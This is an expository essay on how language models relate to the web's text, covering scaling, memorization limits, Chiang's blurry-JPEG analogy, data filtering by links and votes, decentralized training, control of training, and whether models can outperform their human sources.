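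This is a large part of why the web matters to language models. Builders need trillions of tokens to make the third term small, and no other collection of writing that people can easily copy is nearly as large as the web. Ettinger and colleagues considered a source for pretraining only if it could supply enough tokens to make a difference at that scale.

The formula has limits. Its estimated constants apply to one kind of model and one kind of corpus, so a builder cannot use them to predict the effect of better filtering. D is meant to count fresh text, and repeating the same documents more than a few times helps less and less. Most importantly, the formula predicts the loss but not what the model will be able to do, as Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022.

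Overall test scores can be predictable too. Ai2 drew a trend line through the results of its four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the fifth model's average score, about 56.5 out of 100, to within 0.3 points. But the fifth model was only about twice the size of the fourth, and an average over many tasks can rise smoothly even when scores on individual tasks do not.

### How much of the web fits inside

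A trained model is far smaller than its training text. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, the text takes up 60 terabytes, about 430 times as much. Ai2's web text averages closer to 4.5 bytes per token, so the real ratio may be a little higher.

Not all of those 140 gigabytes can hold text, however. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small models can store. A model may complete a sentence correctly without having memorized it, just as it may add two numbers it has never seen together, so they trained the models on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, and each token was chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it carried 11 bits. After training, they calculated how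 many bits an encoder would need for the same sequences if it could use the model. Any reduction from the original number of bits had to come from what the model had memorized.

The saving grew with the number of sequences, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the number of bits used to store each parameter raised the average limit only from 3.5 to 3.8.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes, which is about 1/1,900 of its 60-terabyte corpus. A fairer estimate allows for compression. A good encoder needs only about one bit per byte of ordinary text, so the model could hold about 250 gigabytes of text word for word, or 0.4% of the corpus. Even this estimate is generous, because it leaves no room for grammar, facts or anything else.

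The 3.6 figure is uncertain. The models in these tests had at most 20 million parameters, and the number may not hold exactly for a model thousands of times larger. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method on another kind of small model and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would reduce the share to about 0.1%. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits. With any of these figures, more than 99% of the corpus cannot be in the model word for word. The part that is there is probably mostly passages the model saw many times, which is one reason to remove duplicates.

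The lack of space may help. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with real web text, their models memorized individual passages until they were full. Given more text than they could hold, the models memorized less of it and started to predict new text better. One explanation is that a model without room for each passage has to store what many passages have in common. If so, a model large enough to keep the whole web might have been a worse candidate for an awakened network, because it could have just stored the text.

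### The blurry copy

The best-known description of this relationship is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). It starts with a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. The machine saved space by storing similar-looking patches of an image only once. When someone copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square meters, all three came out labeled 14.13. The copy was sharp, so nothing about it suggested an error.

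Chiang asks readers to imagine that they are about to lose the Internet forever and have a server with 1% of the space they need to save the web's text. They could store the statistical patterns in the text instead of exact copies, and use those patterns to reconstruct the gist of a page on request. He thinks a language model is similarly a blurry copy of the web's text, much as a JPEG, a compressed photo, approximates the original picture. The blur is hard to see because the model fills the gaps with fluent sentences. On this view, a model's false statements, like the wrong room sizes, are plausible details that replace information the compression lost.

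Chiang's comparison is good on several points. His ratio of a hundred to one is, if anything, too low. He also explains why a model often gets the general idea of a subject right but a date or a quotation wrong. If he is also right that a model is a worse copy of the web, the comparison with Vinge's scenario is much weaker, because making such a copy would hardly count as the web waking up.

Chiang considered the argument behind the Hutter Prize that good compression requires understanding. He pointed out that the best way to compress a file containing a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. But GPT-3 had not done this. It added two-digit numbers well but got only about 10% of answers right with five-digit numbers, apparently because it did not carry the 1. Chiang concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic, and that people mistake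 rephrasing for understanding.

That was reasonable evidence in 2023, but it no longer holds. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an extended version of the larger Olmo 3 model, has less than a fifth of GPT-3's parameters and solves 96% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The limit Chiang saw was therefore not a limit of language models in general. Some of this ability comes from training after pretraining, so the score doesn't measure what a model can learn from the web's text alone.

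Chiang also gave a test for his analogy. Saving a JPEG repeatedly makes it worse, and he expected that training a model on another model's output would do the same. If models began to write text good enough to train new models, he wrote, the analogy would no longer apply. Ai2 has since used large amounts of model-written text in the second stage of Olmo 3's training, because its tests showed that such text helped.

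*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), posted on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity a week after Chiang's essay appeared, compares training to making orange juice concentrate. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. Training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from the juice, and generating text adds new randomness back. This comparison seems closer than Chiang's to how the models work. The kettle sentence needed 17 bits besides the model, and those bits recorded which of many possible sentences someone had written. The model drops them and keeps what makes some sentences more likely than others.

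### Tracing answers to their sources

If a model were mainly a blurry copy, its answers should depend mostly on the pages that contain those answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They asked two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions each, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

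The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it and see how the answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. The researchers instead used the loss's response to small changes in the parameters to estimate how much the answer's probability would change if a document had counted slightly more in training. They did this for 5 million pieces of the training text and ranked them by influence for each question. As a check, they removed the highest-ranked documents from a smaller training set and trained again, and accuracy fell much more than when they removed documents at random.

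The answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The researchers did find answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the 5 million documents sampled, but those documents had little influence.

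The influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to solve that type of problem. Twenty questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. For the larger model, the top 100 documents for each of these questions included code or formulas for calculating a slope, usually with different numbers or no numbers. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. The mathematical answers also relied less on any single document. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of websites where people answer each other's technical questions, appeared near the top about ten times as often as they would by chance.

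The study has some important gaps. It covered only a sample of the training text, so the model might have relied on rare documents outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they did find were so clearly relevant. The mathematics was also very simple, and they did not examine training after pretraining. They do not deny that models sometimes just recall an answer they have seen many times.

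Something similar may be true outside mathematics. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026) describes an attempt to trace Olmo's ability to reason about social situations back to its training data. Writing about people and their relationships, especially with a lot of dialogue, had an unusually large influence on that ability.

Chiang's image of a blurry copy therefore works fairly well for facts but poorly for methods. A blurry copy of a page about slopes would give roughly the right answer to the example on that page. These models learned from many such pages how to find the slope of a line that appeared on none of them. People had written out their methods for one another, and training turned those explanations into methods a machine could use. This is good evidence for the reading of Vinge on which the comparison depends, that an intelligence could come from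 what the network stores.

A pretrained model is built from text collected up to a fixed date. Olmo 3's web pages stop at December 31, 2024, and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023, more than two and a half years before the models came out. After pretraining, the parameters do not change as people use the model. For the model to take later events into account, someone has to train it further or include newer text with the question. The network Vinge described, by contrast, would have kept changing as its users wrote to one another.

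## Does the structure of the network play any part?

Links between pages slightly influence which text a model learns from, but readers' votes seem to have mattered more. Training depends heavily on the connections between machines, but these are mostly private and inside data centers. The model learns almost nothing about which site links to which, because the program that extracts text from pages drops the links' addresses.

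### How links guide the crawler

Common Crawl knows of more pages than it can download, so it has to decide which to fetch first. It relies mainly on harmonic centrality, which measures how few clicks it takes to reach a site from the rest of the web. For a site x,

H(x) = the sum of 1/d(y, x) over every other site y,

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site with no route to x adds nothing. If three sites link to x directly and ten others can reach it in two clicks, x scores 3 + 10/2 = 8. A link from a well-connected site shortens many routes at once, so people who link to a site make Common Crawl more likely to fetch its pages, whether or not they have ever thought about AI.

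Writing about website promotion, Burns (2026) argued in *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* that Common Crawl visits well-linked sites more often, so they appear in more of its archives and make up more of the training data. The last step is doubtful because builders who combine archives usually remove duplicates, as Ai2 did, so a page that Common Crawl saved ten times may count only once. A well-linked site gains a larger share of the training data mainly when the crawler fetches pages it would otherwise have missed.

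Links are also a poor guide to the text that builders want. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 3 million documents with ten of the filters that builders use and simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of them. Depending on the filter, a crawler that visited the most central sites first found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as one that visited sites in random order. A crawler given each site's quality in advance would have found 4 to 8 times as many. In one real crawl, the share of each site's known pages that Common Crawl fetched was almost unrelated to the pages' quality.

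These results depend on how the filters score quality, which is only a guess at what will help a model. But Ostendorff also describes an earlier simulation, by Yu and colleagues, that tested models trained on the selected pages. Fetching the pages with the most incoming links gave 69.5% of the performance of the best possible selection. Random crawling gave 78.1%, and a filter that scored the text gave 95.3%.

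Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, had more success using links to select text after the crawl. They ranked 13.9 million sites by how often each lies on the shortest route between two others. Facebook and Wikipedia rank high, while a personal writing blog ranks very low. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on different selections and averaged the scores on 23 tasks. Random selection scored 39.8%. An equal mix of text from central and peripheral sites scored 41.4%, and combining the link measure with a text filter raised the score to 43.8%. Central sites helped more with symbolic reasoning and peripheral ones with facts. A measure similar to PageRank, Google's link-based ranking, gave no improvement.

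A gain of 1.6 points on a small model is modest, but it suggests that a site's position in the network carries some information about its text.

### How votes decide what counts as good text

Readers had a much more direct influence on GPT-2. Its builders thought too much of Common Crawl was unintelligible, so they used Reddit, where people post links and vote on them. They collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least three points, which roughly means three more votes for the post than against it. Pages that nobody had posted on Reddit were left out, however good they were. This method gave them 45 million links and, after cleaning, about 8 million documents.

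Those votes also affected pages that no Reddit user had seen. Other researchers built OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's corpus. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that the Pile, an open corpus, used a filter trained with OpenWebText pages as good examples and ordinary Common Crawl pages as bad ones. Google's filter for its PaLM model used OpenWebText in the same way, along with Wikipedia and books. To pass these filters, a page didn't need votes itself but had to resemble pages that had received them.

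*DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a filter that learned from votes on answers instead of links. Many of its good examples came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers kept a question only if its score was not negative, it had at least three comments, and the best comment had a score of at least five. The other good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by language models. The bad examples were a random sample of web text, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

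The filter learns which words, and which pairs of neighboring words, are more common in the good examples, then estimates how likely each page is to belong with them. The builders typically keep the top 10% of pages. Someone who voted for a clear account of how refrigerators work therefore made a model slightly more likely to be trained on similar explanations from anywhere on the web.

The method can reject good text. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a filter on the same kinds of examples, and it gave many well-written and informative pages almost no chance of being good. The paper suggests that the filter may have learned to reject news articles and other text that does not look like an answer to a question.

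Newer pipelines still use these votes but rely more on models. Ettinger and colleagues used Reddit explanations from the same forum for Olmo 3's filter. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the DataComp-LM filter with a second one trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. All the current filters that Ostendorff lists assess a page by its text alone. These pipelines still use links, but mostly in the form of lists of blocked sites and collections that began with Reddit posts.

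The network's users have therefore helped to choose the text that models are trained on, mostly without knowing it. The network's structure does contribute in this way, but only to the selection of pages. If a builder had chosen the same pages by another method, training would have produced the same model. Goertzel and Kelly expected the links to play a much larger role, as part of the thinking itself.

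### Why training happens in one place

Connections matter in a different way during training. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so developers divide the work among thousands. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds a copy of the model, reads a different part of the batch, and works out how much each parameter should change. The machines then average these updates before starting the next batch, to keep the copies identical.

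An update contains one number for every parameter, so it takes up as much space as the model itself. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. The time needed to send it once depends on the connection:

| Connection | Calculation | Time per update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 megabits per second, typical of a home | 1.12 trillion / 100 million | 11,200 seconds, or about 3.1 hours |
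| 400 gigabits per second, typical of a data center | 1.12 trillion / 400 billion | 2.8 seconds |

Olmo 3's larger model needed about 650,000 updates. Sending that many updates for the 70-billion-parameter model would take about 230 years over the home connection and 21 days over the faster one. Real systems take less time because they send data while they compute and use many links at once, but the faster connection is still 4,000 times as fast as the home one.

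Larger models make the problem worse. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model with 671 billion parameters in the simplest way, over connections of 60 megabits per second, would take 8 days per update and about 5,000 years in total.

Reliability is the other problem. In ordinary training, no machine can start the next step until all of them have finished the last one. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) recount in *Agora* that when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace a broken chip and restart from a saved copy, but nobody can do that with a stranger's computer after its owner has switched it off.

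Vinge was right to put bandwidth on his list of growing quantities, though it matters for a reason he did not give. Training is limited by the bandwidth between chips that a company has bought and wired together. The Internet's bandwidth was enough to carry the text to the model builders.

### Training over the ordinary Internet

Several groups have tried to train models without such a cluster, mostly by making the machines communicate less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts from the same copy of the model and trains alone on its own share of the text for many steps. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference to the others. The sites average these differences, apply the result to the shared copy, and start again.

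The researchers could let each site take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. In the example above, spreading one exchange of 3.1 hours over 500 steps adds about 22 seconds to each step. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation, according to Epoch AI, and a naive extrapolation suggests 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single cluster.

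*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that it calls the largest of this kind. This run also compressed what participants sent. Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, storing each in 2 bits, which made each message at least 146 times smaller. It added whatever it left out to its next update, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. The participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent only about 70 seconds communicating.

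A common estimate of the computation in a training run is 6 operations per parameter per token. This gives the following sizes for the main Internet runs:

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 |

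In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest frontier models had used about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest training runs over the Internet. The gap is probably smaller for some other leading models. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used under 10^26 operations, at most about 200 times as many as Covenant-72B. Some of these Claude models advanced the frontier.

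Covenant-72B's results are respectable, but comparable to those of an older model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school and professional subjects, it got 67.1% right before any further training. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text, got 65.6%. Participation in Covenant-72B was also limited. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, and on average about 17 participants contributed to each round.

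Pluralis-8B is much smaller but comes closer to the idea of a network as one machine. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and gave each participant only one. A piece of text had to pass through at least seven computers, usually over ordinary Internet connections, before the model could make a prediction. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics chips, joined and left hundreds of times. The run was 63% as efficient as a conventional cluster, and the model predicted text almost as well as one the researchers trained centrally.

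This would be the best example so far of the Internet's own hardware producing a language model. It used about 1/4,000 of 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI thinks the bandwidth problem can be solved, and its main doubt is whether volunteers can gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Epoch AI found that training runs over the Internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, but thought they were unlikely to catch up this decade. Nobody seems to have published a run larger than Covenant-72B since March 2026, so growth may already have slowed.

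### Who decides

The writing on the web still comes from the "anarchy" that Vinge admired, since nobody assigned its topics or authors. But fewer people control which of that writing models are trained on. A site's owner can ask crawlers to stay away, though they can ignore the request. Common Crawl decides which pages to fetch for its archives, and each developer decides which pages to keep, how often to repeat them, and what else to add.

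The developers also decide how to train the model, and outsiders usually learn little about it. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what is going on inside AI labs. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the computing power needed for the largest training runs has mostly been in big data centers controlled by a few organizations. But Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow.

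A single company could control a training run even if the machines were spread across many places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a developer could divide one enormous run among a dozen sites across thousands of kilometers.

Openness doesn't remove control either. Marin, an open research project, has been training a model with 535 billion parameters and publishing its code, experiments and logs. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the run depends on computing power donated by a foundation named after Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Lori Huang. Anyone can watch the training, which is unusual and valuable, but most people who wrote the training text have no say in it.

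A company that keeps a model's parameters private can set the price and rules for using it, refuse customers, or withdraw the model. It loses most of this power if it publishes the parameters. Lidin and colleagues released Covenant-72B under a license that lets anyone use and modify it, and they could not realistically withdraw it now.

A recent proposal illustrates how much control the leading developers have. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each lab commit to limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A lab would not cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed several drawbacks of using loss. The labs may never agree on such limits, but they could keep them if they did, whereas nobody could have made a similar promise on behalf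 of USENET.

Language models mostly fail the test that nobody designs or runs the whole, because each model has a developer who chose its text, design and training. The text itself passes the test, and perhaps the industry does too, because no single company controls all the models. Even the training runs conducted over the Internet had gatekeepers. In Covenant-72B, a validator program measured whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions and chose which updates to include. In Pluralis-8B, a program called the Authorizer admitted machines and assigned them to stages. The company behind that project had chosen the model's design and training text before the first volunteer joined.

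## Can a model do more than the people whose writing it learned from?

A model that only repeated its sources could not be superhuman in Vinge's sense, which requires surpassing people in every intellectual and creative respect. In controlled experiments, models trained to imitate their sources have done somewhat better than those sources, by averaging out individual mistakes and by combining facts found only in separate documents. Predicting a text may also take more ability than writing it did, but there is much less evidence that models acquire this extra ability.

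### Averaging out mistakes

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed that a group can be far more reliable than its members. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem covers votes between two answers and assumes that every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right and that the voters' errors are independent.

Suppose 101 people vote and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of this is

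P = the sum of C(101, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(101 − j) for j from 51 to 101 ≈ 0.98,

where C(101, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of 101. On average about 61 people vote correctly. Chance typically moves that number by about five, so it seldom falls as low as 50.

| Voters, each right 60% of the time | Chance that the majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
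| 101 | 98% |

If 60% of the people who answer a question online get it right, and the others all give the same wrong answer, a well-trained language model will assign the right answer a probability of about 0.6. Mahoney's imagined machine picked answers with the same probabilities as people, so it would be right 60% of the time, like the average writer. A program that always picks the model's most probable answer would get this question right every time.

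Most programs that run language models have a setting for this, called the temperature. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities don't change. At 0.2, the probability of the right answer in this example rises from 60% to 88%, and near zero the program almost always picks it.

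Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that, at a temperature of 1, a model that perfectly imitates a mixture of people cannot beat the best of them, assuming they all answer the same range of questions, because its expected score is their average. At a low temperature, it can beat them all if its most probable answers are better than the best person's.

The researchers tested this with chess. Their data came from about a billion games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three small models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next character in written records of the games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and the third up to 1500, the rating Lichess gives newcomers. The models were given neither a board nor the rules. The researchers had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a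 strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings.

At a temperature close to zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. This is a large gain for the weaker model, which had never seen a game by anyone rated above 1000. Most of that gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that the model was avoiding blunders. A weak player makes reasonable moves for a while and then loses a queen, but different players lose it in different ways, so no single blunder is likely to be the most common move.

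The model capped at 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues think the games were not varied enough. In common positions, the players in that dataset chose from a narrower range of moves than the players in the lower-rated datasets. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be much like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes alone don't explain the difference between a player rated 1500 and one rated 2000. This seems plausible, although they could measure variety only in positions that many games had reached, mostly openings and endgames.

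Later work makes another possibility less likely, that such small models cannot play much better than 1500. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) started from the same three models and a fourth of the same size, which another researcher had trained on games without a rating cap. They trained copies of each further on the games of individual grandmasters, and the copies of the fourth model played considerably better.

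Frisoni and colleagues also found a drawback to averaging. A model trained on everyone's games tends to choose safe, typical moves and to suppress rare ones that work. They combined five of their grandmaster models and trained a component to select which to rely on for each move. The combination beat both the individual grandmaster models and models trained on pooled games. But the grandmaster models were much weaker than the grandmasters themselves, whose games had an average rating of 2,817. The models scored only about 0.6 points per game against Stockfish's weakest setting. A model must play about as well as its sources before averaging can make it better than them, and these small models did not.

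The chess result is real but modest. The model plays like a weak player who no longer makes careless mistakes. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Averaging works only if people make different mistakes. Voters usually share evidence, language and assumptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this correlates their errors even if they never speak to each other. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same myth, a model that picks the most probable answer will repeat it more consistently than they do.

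Even a small correlation does a lot of damage. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. For 101 voters and a correlation of 0.1, this is 101/11, or about 9. Nine independent voters who are each right 60% of the time have a correct majority only 73% of the time, compared with 98% for 101. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar result for language models that vote: if their errors are correlated, the majority's error rate stays above a fixed floor however many models join.

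Language models make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Overlapping training text is one plausible cause.

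*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the results of a majority vote among 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote did poorly because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Better methods of combining answers can recover some of the benefit. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of real events and trained two programs on the outcomes of earlier questions to weight the models' answers. Both programs were more accurate than any single model. Voting among many answers from one model also works well when the model makes a different mistake each time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which voting raised a model's score on grade-school math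 problems by 17.9 points. But voting adds less as a model improves, and taking more answers does not help on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

These results are about models voting, but the web's "voters" are the people who write it. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated the writers. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, created experts who each believed some of the facts and got others wrong, and trained GPT-2 on paragraphs written from the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The right answer could win with so little support because the experts' errors were random and spread over many wrong answers.

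Abreu and colleagues then looked at specialists, since people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. In these runs, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but was reliable on some topics. With enough experts, the model still got nearly everything right when they wrote mostly about what they knew, but it did worse when they wrote more about other topics.

This is probably closer to how a model comes to know more than any one of its sources. No individual knows both cryptography and international law as well as a good chatbot seems to. The chatbot can learn law from lawyers and cryptography from cryptographers, without averaging the two groups, if experts wrote most of the text on each subject. The web only partly meets this condition, because plenty of people write about medicine or economics without knowing much about either. Models may partly correct for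 this. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), earlier experiments found that models learn more from sources that the rest of their training text has shown to be reliable.

### Combining what different people wrote

Knowing everything a lawyer and a cryptographer know is still different from working out something neither of them knows. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that none of its training documents stated.

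Researchers took OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had already learned a lot of geography, and trained it further on about 25,000 short statements. Each gave the distance or direction between a known city and one of five places with names like "City 50337". One of the places was Paris. A single distance only puts a place somewhere on a circle around the known city, but several circles together pick out a point. The researchers used known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away and added some error to the distances, so no single statement was enough to identify a place. Then they asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances or letting it write out its reasoning.

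On average, it named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the other choices came from neighboring countries. The researchers tried four other kinds of hidden fact:

| Hidden fact | What the training examples contained | How GPT-3.5 did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How biased a coin is | Single coin flips | Low accuracy, but its probabilities separated a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 trained models |
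| A simple function, such as x + 14 | Pairs of inputs and outputs | Wrote correct definitions for most simple functions and struggled with more complex ones |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of the variables were odd or even | Gave the correct values 80% probability on average |
| Which two functions produced a set of numbers | Inputs and outputs, with no function named | Predicted the numbers almost perfectly but did poorly at identifying the functions |

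These inferences seem to happen during training. GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks when the researchers put up to 200 of the documents into the question instead of training it on them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them, so the ability may grow with model size.

However, the experiment shows less than it may seem to. The model had already learned where Paris was, and inferred only that an unfamiliar name referred to it. Anyone with a map and the same distances could have done this. The experiment also used thousands of training examples for each hidden fact, while a real clue might appear on three web pages among billions. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make more complex inferences of this kind.

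Abreu and colleagues tested a harder case, where the model had to combine two facts from different experts. For example, one expert might know which company a person works for and another which city the company is in, but no expert knows which city the person works in. A model with 1 billion parameters learned nearly all the single facts but answered only 34% of the combined questions. Guessing from simple patterns in the text would have scored 20%. Rewording the training paragraphs in various ways raised the score to 37%.

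The score rose to over 60% when the model wrote down the intermediate step, in this case the name of the company. Each half was then a question that some expert could have answered. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so this limitation probably affects them much less than the 34% suggests.

For the comparison with Vinge's scenario, a model's ability to combine what different people wrote matters more than its ability to average it. If a fact follows from two pages by people who never met, the network in a sense contains that fact although no user knows it. A model that draws the conclusion has found something that no single page contains. The experiments show that training on text can produce this ability, but only for facts that the researchers had hidden themselves.

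### Is predicting harder than writing?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) asked readers to imagine predicting all the text on the Internet, one word at a time. He argued that this task could require more intelligence than even the smartest of the writers had, because predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than writing a realistic one.

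One of his examples was a list of numbers with their prime factors. Suppose a page has the line "8,633 = 89 × 97". The author could choose 89 and 97, multiply them, and write the product first. A model that reads "8,633 =" has to find the factors. The smaller one must be one of the 24 primes below 93, so a model that cannot factor might give each of these a probability of 1/24, for a loss of about 4.6 bits, while a model that can factor has a loss close to zero. Training would therefore favor the ability to factor, even though the author only had to multiply.

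Much ordinary text is harder to predict than to write. Scientists write down the result of an experiment after they have seen it, while a model has to predict it from the description of the method. Journalists report events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. People can spend hours on a paragraph, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a model gets only a limited number of steps for each token. Even mistakes make the task harder, because predicting exactly which ones a person will make requires understanding that person very well.

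This is a good argument against a fixed ceiling at human level. Commenters on the post mostly accepted that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond that point. Several objected to Yudkowsky's further claim that the training task is harder than "being an actual human", since people also face tasks that nobody can do perfectly. The argument doesn't show how far a real model will get. Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-4 was still less smart than a human in many ways, and that no such model would factor large numbers.

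A model might not learn what perfect prediction would require, because learning it can lower the loss by very little. If one token in a million on the web were a prime factor like 89, learning to factor would lower the average loss by less than five millionths of a bit, and training would probably use the model's parameters for something more common. The fixed number of steps per token may also be too small for the calculation, and a model can often lower its loss by memorizing the answer instead.

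Douven's forecasting experiment is a fairly direct test of the news example, and it suggests that memorizing is common. He took questions from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, and had models answer them using only what they had learned in training. Large commercial models led small ones by 35.8% on the full set of questions, but by only 8.9% on questions settled after all the models' training had ended. Much of the apparent forecasting skill was evidently knowledge of what had already happened.

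Although the models had trained on an enormous amount of news, they were also substantially less accurate than the crowd of hobbyists on Manifold, even when Douven used the market's odds from the date when each model's training text ended. His prompt asked for only brief thinking, and models that reason for longer or search for news might do better.

Prediction can produce abilities that nobody taught directly. To predict games from lists of moves, the chess models had to work out where the pieces stood and how they move. But in *Connecting the Dots*, on the task with two unnamed functions, GPT-3.5 predicted the numbers almost perfectly and still could not reliably identify the functions that had produced them. A model may therefore learn more than its sources in order to predict them, yet be unable to use that knowledge when asked a question.

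*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that describing a model by its training task confuses two levels. At the level where a model just predicts tokens, it says, a person just predicts their next sensory input. This is a fair reply to the claim that predicting text rules out real ability, but only tests of the models can show that the ability is there.

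### Imitation and innovation

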